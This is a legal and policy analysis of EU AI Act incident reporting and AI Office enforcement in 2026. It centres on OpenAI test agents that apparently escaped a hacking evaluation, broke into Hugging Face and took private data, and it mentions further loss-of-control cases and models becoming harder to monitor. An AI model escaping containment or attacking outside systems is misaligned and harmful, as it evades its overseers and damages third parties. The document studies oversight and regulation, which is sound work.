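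Hugging Face was a capable victim, but it could see only the attack and not whose model was behind it. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but did not look at them in time. Between 16 and 20 July, nobody had connected the attack to those records. The AI Office could have tried to, by asking every provider of a systemic-risk model whether its agents had been active at Hugging Face that weekend. There are few such providers, and OpenAI had the answer in its logs. Before August, answering such a request would have been voluntary, and Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. The Code encourages reports from outsiders, but that helps little when the victim does not know who the developer is.

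OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI also called it a warning shot and added, "We got lucky this time". The attack had one clear advantage over a notification as a source of information about capabilities, because it showed what an OpenAI model could do against real systems before outsiders could use it. But the warning came only because the model escaped and caused damage. If OpenAI had kept the model isolated, evidence of the same abilities would have stayed in its test results, which the incident duty does not require anyone to send to Brussels.

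## The dispute over incidents with unreleased models

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack within a day of linking it to its own agents. It later attributed the break-in mainly to a research model it had never intended to release. Lawyers disagree about whether a provider has to report an incident with such a model. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the early briefings by OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, although the Commission official it quotes did not use that word. If the briefings were voluntary, another company could have said nothing without breaking the law.

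### Article 2(8) and the definitions behind it

Article 2(8) exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's website. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exemption to product-oriented research and testing, so a company can rely on it for purely commercial work. Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills in a sealed computer environment is clearly exempt.

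*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's August 2026 analysis for the German think tank cep, concludes that the case likely falls outside the reporting duty. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, while Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models that are on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release. He thinks aviation handles this problem better, since its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

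The Article 2(8) exemption is one of several obstacles to a duty to report incidents with unreleased models. Without it, the Act would still apply only to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and Article 3(63) would still exclude from its definition models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Zhang Ying argues that the definitions of model, provider and market placement together exclude models in internal testing from Chapter V, including its incident duty. Zhang thinks the legislators had a finished, static model in mind.

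The Act closes part of this gap for AI systems. A company that builds an AI system and uses it itself in the EU counts as putting it into service, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring program for its own branches has duties under the Act even if it never sells the program. The Act has no equivalent clause for general-purpose models.

### When a test escapes

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole when an experimental AI agent leaves a controlled environment". There are two ways to turn his claim into a legal argument.

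One argument is that OpenAI's test became real-world testing once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. That definition fits the incident poorly, because OpenAI had planned a laboratory test and lost control of it.

The other argument is better, because Article 2(8) exempts activities, and breaking into another company's network is not research, testing or development. A supervisor could accept that the test was exempt until the agents got out and treat everything afterwards as outside the exemption.

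However, this only removes the exemption. The Commission would still need a reason why the Act applies to a model that nobody has placed on the market, and Uuk's argument doesn't include one. An escaped agent could not easily count as placed on the market, because that requires someone to supply the model in the course of business.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption. If the exemption covers models that break out of their tests, he says, the Act "would need to be updated".

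### Internal use and the model's life cycle

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. Lagodinsky replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

The Commission's answer has some basis in its guidelines, which already count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The guidelines reach this rule by reversing the exemption in recital 97, under which the duties on models do not apply to purely internal processes that do neither.

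It is hard to see how a hacking test could be essential to a service. If testing a model in order to sell it were enough, almost all product testing would count as placement on the market, and Article 2(8) would exempt almost nothing.

The condition about people's rights fits the facts better, because OpenAI's agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face. If any of that data concerned people in the EU, the company's internal use arguably affected their rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU was affected. Their answers could matter for this argument.

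This reading has the odd consequence that the model would enter the market at the moment it did damage. The notification duty would then be useless, because it would start after the event. The timing is less of a problem for incident reports, which are due only after harm anyway. Still, a company could dispute this reading by citing the European Commission, which states on one of its pages about the Act that research and prototyping before a model "is released on the market" are not subject to the rules. The page makes no exception for escaped models.

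Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models, goes further than the Commission in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). He argues that the Act generally applies once a company deploys a model or system internally, for example by letting staff use it for daily work. On this view, Article 2(8) covers only earlier activities, which Apollo Research lists as experiments, planning, pre-training and techniques that improve a model after pre-training. The main exception would be Article 2(6), for models and systems that exist solely for scientific research and development.

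Pistillo calls the question open and notes that the Act, unlike California's SB 53, does not expressly mention internal deployment. Several of his arguments also rest on rules for AI systems, so they don't lead directly to the duty in Article 55. They could bring OpenAI's test agents under the Act as systems, but the only systems that require incident reports are high-risk ones, and agents in a hacking test are unlikely to qualify.

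Another argument is that Article 2(8) cannot exempt everything before release, because other parts of the Act and the Code would then make no sense. Freshfields points out that recitals 114 and 115 require providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks and protect the model throughout its life cycle. Recital 115 also mentions incidents caused by a model's development. Signatories of the Code promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and the notification duty can apply before training starts.

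The Act therefore most likely applies to models that a company intends to sell in the EU, even before their release. The life-cycle argument does little to show that it also covers models that will never be for sale.

There is one exception, because the Commission counts models built from the same large pre-training run as one model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that this rule applies both before and after release. If OpenAI had built its research model from the same run as a model it already sold in Europe, the Commission could treat the research model as already on the market when it was tested. To check whether the two models shared a run, the AI Office would need OpenAI's training records.

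### Three variants of the Hugging Face case

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance describes GPT-5.6 Sol as a released product available in Europe. If OpenAI had tested only that model, Article 2(8) would not protect the company, because the testing came after the model was placed on the market.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity. OpenAI might object that its customers get these safeguards, so the tested version was not the one on sale. But the classifiers are filters around the model, and removing them does not produce a new model. OpenAI would have had to report the incident if it caused one of the listed harms. The only likely exception would be the grace period to August 2027, if the model descended from one that was on the EU market before August 2025.

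The actual incident involved both a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased one. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement supports both claims, because a released model happened to take part this time and may not next time.

Article 3(49) covers indirect causes, so the released model need not have carried out the break-in. OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that agents could reuse working exploits that other agents posted on the improvised message board. If an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol contributed one step that the research model then used, that would probably count as an indirect cause.

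Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion is also enough to call for a report. On 21 July OpenAI knew that agents based on both models had taken part but did not yet have a full account of which had done what, and a signatory in that position should report.

Küsters treats the case as one of an unreleased model and does not discuss GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it. This omission is the main weakness in his conclusion about Hugging Face, though his reasoning still applies to cases that involve no released model.

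A report on the mixed case would also tell the AI Office something about the unreleased model. Under the Code, the report should describe the chain of events, and OpenAI could hardly do that without mentioning the model that did most of the work. But OpenAI could argue that it had to analyse only the released model's part, which would leave the more important model out of the root-cause analysis.

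If an incident involves only an unreleased model, whether the company must report it depends on the company's plans. If it intends to sell the model in the EU, the life-cycle argument is fairly strong, and the Commission would probably expect a report. The company could reply that it had not yet decided on a European launch, and outsiders could hardly prove otherwise.

If the company never intends to release the model, it probably has no duty to report. The Commission could still argue that the internal use affected people's rights in the EU. It could also rely on Article 55(1)(c), which requires a provider to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without expressly limiting this to the model it sells. OpenAI is a provider because of its other models, so on this reading it would have to report incidents with all its models, including unreleased ones.

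The Court of Justice might find this reading too broad, because recital 115 links the incident to the model that poses the systemic risk. The reading would also produce strange results, since a company with one model on the European market would have to report every serious incident in its laboratory, while a company that had never released a model would not have to report any, however capable its models were.

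Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. This is good advice for a company that wants to avoid a fine, but supervisors may still not receive reports, because a company willing to risk a dispute has several respectable arguments for not sending them.

### The wiki and the need for harm

Even where the Act covers the model, an incident must have led to one of the harms in Article 3(49) to count as serious. The German wiki is a good test of this requirement if we assume that only released models had used it, so that the exemption plays no part.

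*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the episode with the definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The only remaining criterion is serious harm to property, and Hennis thinks what happened to the wiki falls far short of it.

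The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems supports him. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the factors for judging harm to property include the property's significance and whether the damage is permanent. The wiki was nearly dormant, and researchers could recover its deleted pages. The owner may have had a lot of cleaning up to do, but that is not serious harm in any ordinary sense. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which makes borderline cases unpredictable, but the wiki doesn't seem to be a borderline case.

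The agents' attempts to exploit flaws in the site don't change this, because a near miss alone never triggers a report. If those methods had disabled a hospital's appointment system, OpenAI might have owed a report within days, even though the models' abilities would have been the same.

Hennis assumes that OpenAI reported the wiki, which Euractiv disputes. If it did, he thinks it had good reasons to go beyond its duty. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just promised to disclose more, so insisting on a narrow definition would have looked bad. A company under less public pressure, or one that never signed the Code, might decide differently about the same facts.

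Hennis points out that the Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and that near misses can be grounds for reassessing the Safety and Security Framework or updating a Model Report. The AI Office receives both documents, so it could learn of an episode like the wiki this way. But the company first has to conclude that the near miss undermines its earlier judgment of the risk, and there may be no Model Report to update for a model it never intends to release.

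American laws have a similar problem. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident rules of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the highest threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack clearly meets all the conditions of this category. The EU's threshold for harm is much lower, so European law would catch more incidents. But their main objection applies to both, which is that reports are meant to inform the authorities of a danger, so it makes little sense to require proof of the danger before anyone has to report.

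### Why unreleased models matter most for a warning

The newest capabilities exist first in models that only their developers can use. Pistillo gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often working with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public ones. The gap between internal and public models may widen if companies use AI to speed up their own research. Andrš considers the question of internal models especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves.

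Suppose a company finishes a model in March and uses it to help build the next one, with a European release planned for September. In April the model breaks out of a test and gets into a supplier's network. If the company reports this and the AI Office quickly passes on a warning, a hospital that needs three months to close its worst security gaps can do so before September. If the company relies on the research exemption instead, the hospital may hear nothing until the model goes on sale, and so miss the five months in which a warning would have been most useful.

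The dispute also gives companies that want to avoid reports a reason to run their riskiest tests only on unreleased models, and to leave open whether they will ever sell those models in Europe. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic chose their test models for this reason. They have an obvious technical reason to test their newest models, which are usually unreleased.

Lagodinsky says that the risk "materializes with technological availability", not when the public gets the model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose to tell the Commission, so the legal question did not delay the information. If a company were less cooperative, the AI Office could try to demand answers under Article 91. But that power also applies to providers of general-purpose models, so the company could raise the same objection.

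## What the AI Office did with its new powers, August to December 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information that companies had previously given it voluntarily. A notification contains little more than a compute figure, and the summer's incident reports had arrived one by one; some were late and some never came. If the Office asked good questions and got quick answers, it could make up for much of what the two duties leave out.

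### From questions to fines

Articles 88 to 94 of the Act set out the Commission's powers over model providers, and Article 101 covers fines. Article 88 makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on models, which it does through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor providers and take complaints from companies that build on their models | Complaint channel open since August |
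| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests in August and November |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have outside experts do so | None |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | None |
| 101 | Impose fines | None |

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Office wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). That label could mislead a company because the rules seem to be stricter for model providers than for providers of the AI systems the Office supervises.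 A system provider may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only for a wrong or misleading answer. For model providers, Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request, answering misleadingly or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It can demand access through the model's interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. This is the only power that would give the Office its own evidence of what a model can do. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra rested on access that the companies had agreed to give, so they don't show how a compulsory evaluation would go. One EU official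 admitted in October that trouble over access like that with Mythos could arise again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

Lawyers disagree about how far the Office can go after an evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask providers to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told MLex that the Office's strongest power is to impose fines. He also said it cannot restrict models from the European market, which contradicts Article 93.

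However, the Commission can only "request" a measure. The provider has to carry it out, and if it refuses, the Commission's sanction is a fine under Article 101. Scannell is therefore wrong about the power but largely right about how it is enforced. He adds that a restriction might achieve little if the model remained available on the internet. This is certainly true of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Commission can require a company to stop distributing such a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

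The Commission may use Article 93 to request measures that make a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative. But Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the incident duty. The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". If a company simply failed to report an incident, a fine would be the more obvious response.

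The Office may hold a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If a provider offers commitments during it, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, though the authority can skip this in an emergency.

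The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. A company might accept a fine that large if the alternative were to withdraw its leading model from a market of 450 million people.

### The requests of August

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm deals with the Office on behalf of providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

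The Office sent two sets of questions. According to Mondaq, one concerned the security of models, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the Office's informal dialogues. The often-quoted figure of 30 companies is therefore a poor measure of the supervision of dangerous capabilities, because most of these companies probably got questions about copyright. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

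The Commission did not publish the list of recipients. Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms among the recipients, in an interview summarised in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). None of the Chinese firms was on the Code's list of signatories, so the Office had less reason to expect voluntary documents from them.

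Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October, when she told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This was the right thing to ask after the summer's incidents, but the questions seem to have been about safeguards and procedures. Neither Virkkunen nor the law firms mention any request for a model's test results or for a comparison with earlier models. The Office would need these to spot a capability leap, and could have requested them under the same article.

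By 9 November all the companies had replied, and the Office was still analysing the answers.

### Further questions and the missing overall picture

Sources disagree on the date of the next step. Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents "last Friday", which Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* dates to 6 November. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission approached the companies in October. They may have meant the August requests, which press reports in mid-October described as part of an investigation into the incidents. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a report from the small French technology site KultureGeek, mentions two requests to each company, which fits August and November with no separate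 request in October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she gave it herself three days after the event.

The Office asked both companies:

- how many incidents there had been, and which models had caused them;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

Uuk says the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Companies currently catch much misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. If this stopped working, they would detect fewer incidents and report fewer to the Office.

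In Lisbon, Virkkunen said the Office needed to ask because the Commission did not have an overall picture of incidents, although companies must always report them and "we have seen these reports". The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, she said. One reason she gave was that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She added that there had been incidents at other companies too. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports the same conversation.

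Her admission matters because she is the politician responsible for the system and had no reason to understate how well it worked. A regulator that receives a report of every serious incident should not need to ask how many there have been. Reports could be missing because of the narrow definition of a serious incident, the dispute over unreleased models or poor monitoring inside the companies. The November questions cannot fix poor monitoring, since a company that missed an incident will also leave it out of its answer.

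There were also more cases than the four best-known ones. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen listed losses of control over agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that test models, in her speech to the panel on 9 October. The agents had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States. The Office sent its November questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear how it was following up the others.

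The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, if KultureGeek's date is right. That is 18 days after the questions, quick enough to be useful while a model is still in training. The delay was in sending the questions. On 21 July, OpenAI had revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Office could compel answers from 2 August, but it sent its first known binding questions about the incidents 96 days after that date.

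### The planned proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Legally, the Commission was still gathering information, although news reports in October had already called the case an investigation. As of early December, it had not announced the opening of proceedings or fined anyone under these rules.

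Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and let the company respond. A decision would probably take many months.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In such a case, unlike one about late or missing incident reports, the Commission would not have to prove that a particular event met the definition of a serious incident. But the case may not settle which incidents with unreleased models a company has to report.

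The Commission has become firmer about whether the Act applies to such models. In September it told MLex that it would judge each incident separately. In October an official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this reading to lead to legal disputes. Regnier similarly said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market, The New Indian Express reports.

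This explains why the Office asked where the EU was affected. If the agents had harmed only American organisations, the Commission would have no case under its own reading. Of the known incidents, the one at the German wiki has the clearest link to Europe, but the wiki suffered little damage. Hugging Face suffered real damage, and the Commission seems to think the company's importance to European developers is enough of a link. OpenAI could still argue that nobody had placed the research model on the EU market, and the Court of Justice might agree.

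If the Commission's reading stands, it would help with reporting after a model escapes. It would do little for early warning, because the rules would still not cover a model that showed the same abilities inside a secure test.

Politics could also slow the case. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. He threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to The Next Web. On the other side, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter in November with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also point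 out that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

### Staff and technical capacity

Published counts of the AI Office's staff differ. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament in June 2026, Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and in October The New Indian Express put the whole Office at around 125. The gaps are small, and unfilled posts or different ways of counting could explain them.

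If the unit divided 36 people evenly among the four systemic risks the Commission names, each risk would get nine. The same people presumably also have to read safety frameworks and Model Reports, hold dialogues with companies, analyse the answers to the August requests and prepare any formal case. A detailed Model Report may run to hundreds of pages, and some companies release several important models a year.

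Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups, among them Benifei and Lagodinsky, warned the Commission on 18 May that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Since then the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, a post that was vacant when Anthropic announced Mythos. *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (Nair, 2026) reports that the Office was also recruiting about 40 contract staff, with a deadline of 8 September, but the article draws larger conclusions than its evidence supports and its figure may be unreliable. The posts included lawyers and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so only some of the recruits would be able to test a model. Given the September deadline, few could have started work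 before the end of the year.

In 2025 the Commission also put out a tender worth about €9 million, divided by type of risk, for outside help with evaluating models. These contractors could run tests that the Office doesn't have the staff for, but they need access to the models, which they had struggled to get before August.

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. These figures are not recent, and the comparison is rough because the €9 million excludes the AI Office's salaries. Still, the institute had roughly three times as many technical staff as the EU unit, and they did not have to enforce a law, which helps explain how it could test Mythos Preview so quickly.

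Unlike the institute, the AI Office can compel companies, but it has fewer people to use that power. Staff probably matter more at first for getting warning of a capability leap, because a skilled team with voluntary access can measure a new model in days, while a small team that legally demands access still has to do the testing. The legal power becomes decisive if a company refuses to cooperate, which is also when a government would most want to know what the model can do.

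### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act lets independent experts raise an alarm without waiting for a company to report. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Bengio and Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter.

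Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. An alert must give reasons, a point of contact at the provider and the relevant facts. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, which means 31 of 60 members if every seat is filled. The Commission set this requirement in an implementing regulation and justified it by the consequences an alert could have for a company.

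After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to investigate once it has informed the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It doesn't have to investigate, but a formal warning from its own experts would be hard to ignore.

Neither ground for an alert requires actual harm, training compute above 10^25 FLOP or notification by the provider. An alert could therefore cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which would have fallen below the compute threshold, if its published results placed it among the most advanced models. The panel could also have written an alert about Mythos Preview in April, based on the British tests, if the panel had existed by then.

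But the experts have to learn about the model first. They can draw on public results, and the Office can share information with them because all members have signed a confidentiality declaration. Some members work for organisations that test models before release, but those organisations' contracts with AI companies may forbid them to share results. Getting a majority of 60 part-time experts in different countries to agree will also take time, even though the Office must provide a secure interface for sending alerts. Alerts are therefore better suited to risks that have been building for weeks than to ones that appear overnight.

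There is no public sign that the panel had issued an alert by early December. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, does not mention one. That is only weak evidence that none was issued, because the Commission might keep an alert confidential while questioning the provider.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well developers can monitor their models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Virkkunen's opening remarks and the Office's later question about monitoring suggest that the discussion influenced what the Office asked companies. Such advice may be more useful than formal alerts because it needs no vote.

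### Where a report goes after it arrives

Suppose the AI Office learns from an incident report that a new model can break into hospital networks with little help. It can question the provider, but it does not run hospitals' defences, so the information has to reach the hospitals through national authorities.

Some reports go to national authorities from the start, because Article 55 requires providers to inform those authorities "as appropriate". The Act does not define when this is appropriate, and it sets no deadline for the AI Office to forward a report about a model. In March 2026, most member states had no contact point on the Commission's list.

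The AI Board has one representative from each member state and mainly advises and coordinates, according to Marcelin. The AI Office must inform it of measures under Articles 91 to 94, so the member states should have heard about the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its meeting on 18 November, the Board received an overview of technological developments. Uuk reports that on 16 November the Office gave the Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, an overview that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Office therefore passes on what it learns, in general terms. But the Board's next meeting was due only in early March 2027, too late for an urgent warning unless the Office contacts members before then.

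ENISA is the most natural recipient of a warning about hacking abilities. The Commission told MLex in September that it was working with the agency on the summer's incidents. ENISA also supports the CSIRTs network, which links the national teams that respond to computer security incidents, and EU-CyCLONe, which links the national officials who manage large cyber crises. Either could get technical advice to hospitals far faster than the AI Board. But the AI Act does not connect the AI Office's reports to these networks, so a report about a model will reach cyber defenders only if someone in the Commission or ENISA decides it concerns them. There is no equally obvious recipient for warnings about other risks, such as a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon.

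Confidentiality makes this harder but does not prevent it. Article 78 obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information obtained under the Act, but does not affect their rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. The Office could therefore tell national authorities that a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, and hospitals could receive advice on fixing it, without anyone revealing how the company trained the model. Sharing confidential details with a country outside the EU, for example to compare results with the British institute, requires a confidentiality arrangement with that country.

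In practice, officials may hesitate to disclose what a report says, because it might name a victim, describe an unfixed flaw or include test results that the company considers secret. A careless disclosure could help attackers or discourage companies from reporting. The European Commission also promises to keep information from whistleblowers, complainants and companies that build on models confidential. Officials would have only hours or days to separate the information defenders need from the information that must stay secret.

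A standard format for such warnings, agreed with ENISA and the companies in advance, would save much of this time, but none is public. CERT-EU issued its advice within weeks of Mythos because Anthropic and the British institute had already published the important facts. The Office has not yet had to turn a confidential report into a warning.

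## What the two duties would show in a sudden capability leap

No model has yet gone through a sudden leap with both duties and the Commission's powers in force throughout, so this section uses a hypothetical case. The company from the compute example starts its run of 5×10^26 FLOP on 1 April 2027 and finishes it on 13 September. It has signed the Code's safety chapter, already sells an older systemic-risk model in Europe, and intends from the start to sell the new one there too. The rules in this case are the same as in December 2026.

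### Ten months of one model

In April (month 1) the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it does so on 15 April. The Office now has the compute figure and an explanation of it. If the company calculated the figure by multiplying chips by hours, the explanation also gives the planned length of the run, so an official could work out that training will end in mid-September. The notification does not describe what the model will be able to do.

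Under the Code, the company sends the Office its Safety and Security Framework by about 20 May. The Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, says the Framework must include trigger points, which set when the company runs quick tests on a model. Suppose the company sets one after every 10^26 FLOP and one after each round of further training, and forecasts that its models will reach the next risk tier for hacking in the summer of 2028.

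From June to August the company does not have to tell the Office anything about the new model. It tests the model about once a month and keeps the results. The Office may learn more from the older model's Model Report, which must describe the techniques the company intends to use on that model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. An update in July could therefore mention a new training method planned for the autumn. But the company can skip the update if the older model has not changed since the previous update.

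Training ends in September (month 6), and neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to report this. The model finds two in ten of the security flaws that a skilled attacker would find, about what the company expected. Staff start using it to write software and help train its successor.

This internal use might already count as placing the model on the market. In answers from December 2024, the European Commission wrote that a model is on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. It made an exception for internal processes that are not essential to a service and do not affect people's rights, but not for systemic-risk models. Under that reading, if the company's engineers in Dublin used an in-house coding assistant built on the model, the Model Report would be due in September, four months earlier than planned. The company would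 probably reply that the later guidelines of July 2025 do not treat systemic-risk models differently on this point.

On 15 November (month 8) the company finishes a round of further training that took little compute. The model now finds nine in ten of the flaws. The company owes no new notification, because this is still the same model, and it has not yet written a Model Report to update. It should notice the jump in its own tests, and must then decide whether the risks are still acceptable.

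If the Office hears of the jump at all, it should be through the Framework. Signatories promise to keep the Framework up to date, and the Code lists materially changed capabilities among the possible grounds for reassessing it. The company's forecast of summer 2028 is now wrong by more than half a year. The company must send the Office a corrected version within five business days of confirming it. However, the Code sets no deadline for the reassessment itself, and the company could argue that its Framework still works well and needs no urgent change.

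The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic might make companies more careful here. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggests the Commission may treat the 2026 break-ins as failures to assess risk. If it does, a company that ignored its own test results in November could face the same charge.

On 6 December (month 9), agents running on the model escape from a hacking test and copy patient records from a French company that makes software for clinics. The developer notices the same day. It may not have to report the incident, because of the research exemption. But it plans a European release, and the Commission says it will apply the Act to models that escape and affect the EU market. A careful company would therefore send the initial report by 11 December.

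This report would be the Office's first evidence of what the model can do to a real target. Officials might not recognise it as evidence of a leap, because they would have no earlier result to compare it with and the company can submit its root-cause analysis later. The first intermediate report, due on 8 January, should include that analysis if it is finished.

The company releases the model on 17 January 2028 (month 10), and its Model Report is due the same day. The report must contain all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a description of how the company has used the model, including in developing other models. With this information, an official could now see the whole jump. If the company uses the Code's option to delay, the Office first gets an interim report that justifies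 the release and covers any new methods that change the risks, with the full results due by 7 February.

| Message | Reaches the AI Office | Days before release | What it reveals about the leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 15 April | 277 | Nothing beyond the scale of the run |
| Framework | About 20 May | 242 | A forecast that proves wrong |
| Updated Framework | After 15 November, no fixed date | At most 63 | That the company has changed its forecast |
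| Incident report | 11 December | 37 | What the model did in one attack |
| Model Report | 17 January to 7 February | 0, or up to 21 days late | Full test results |

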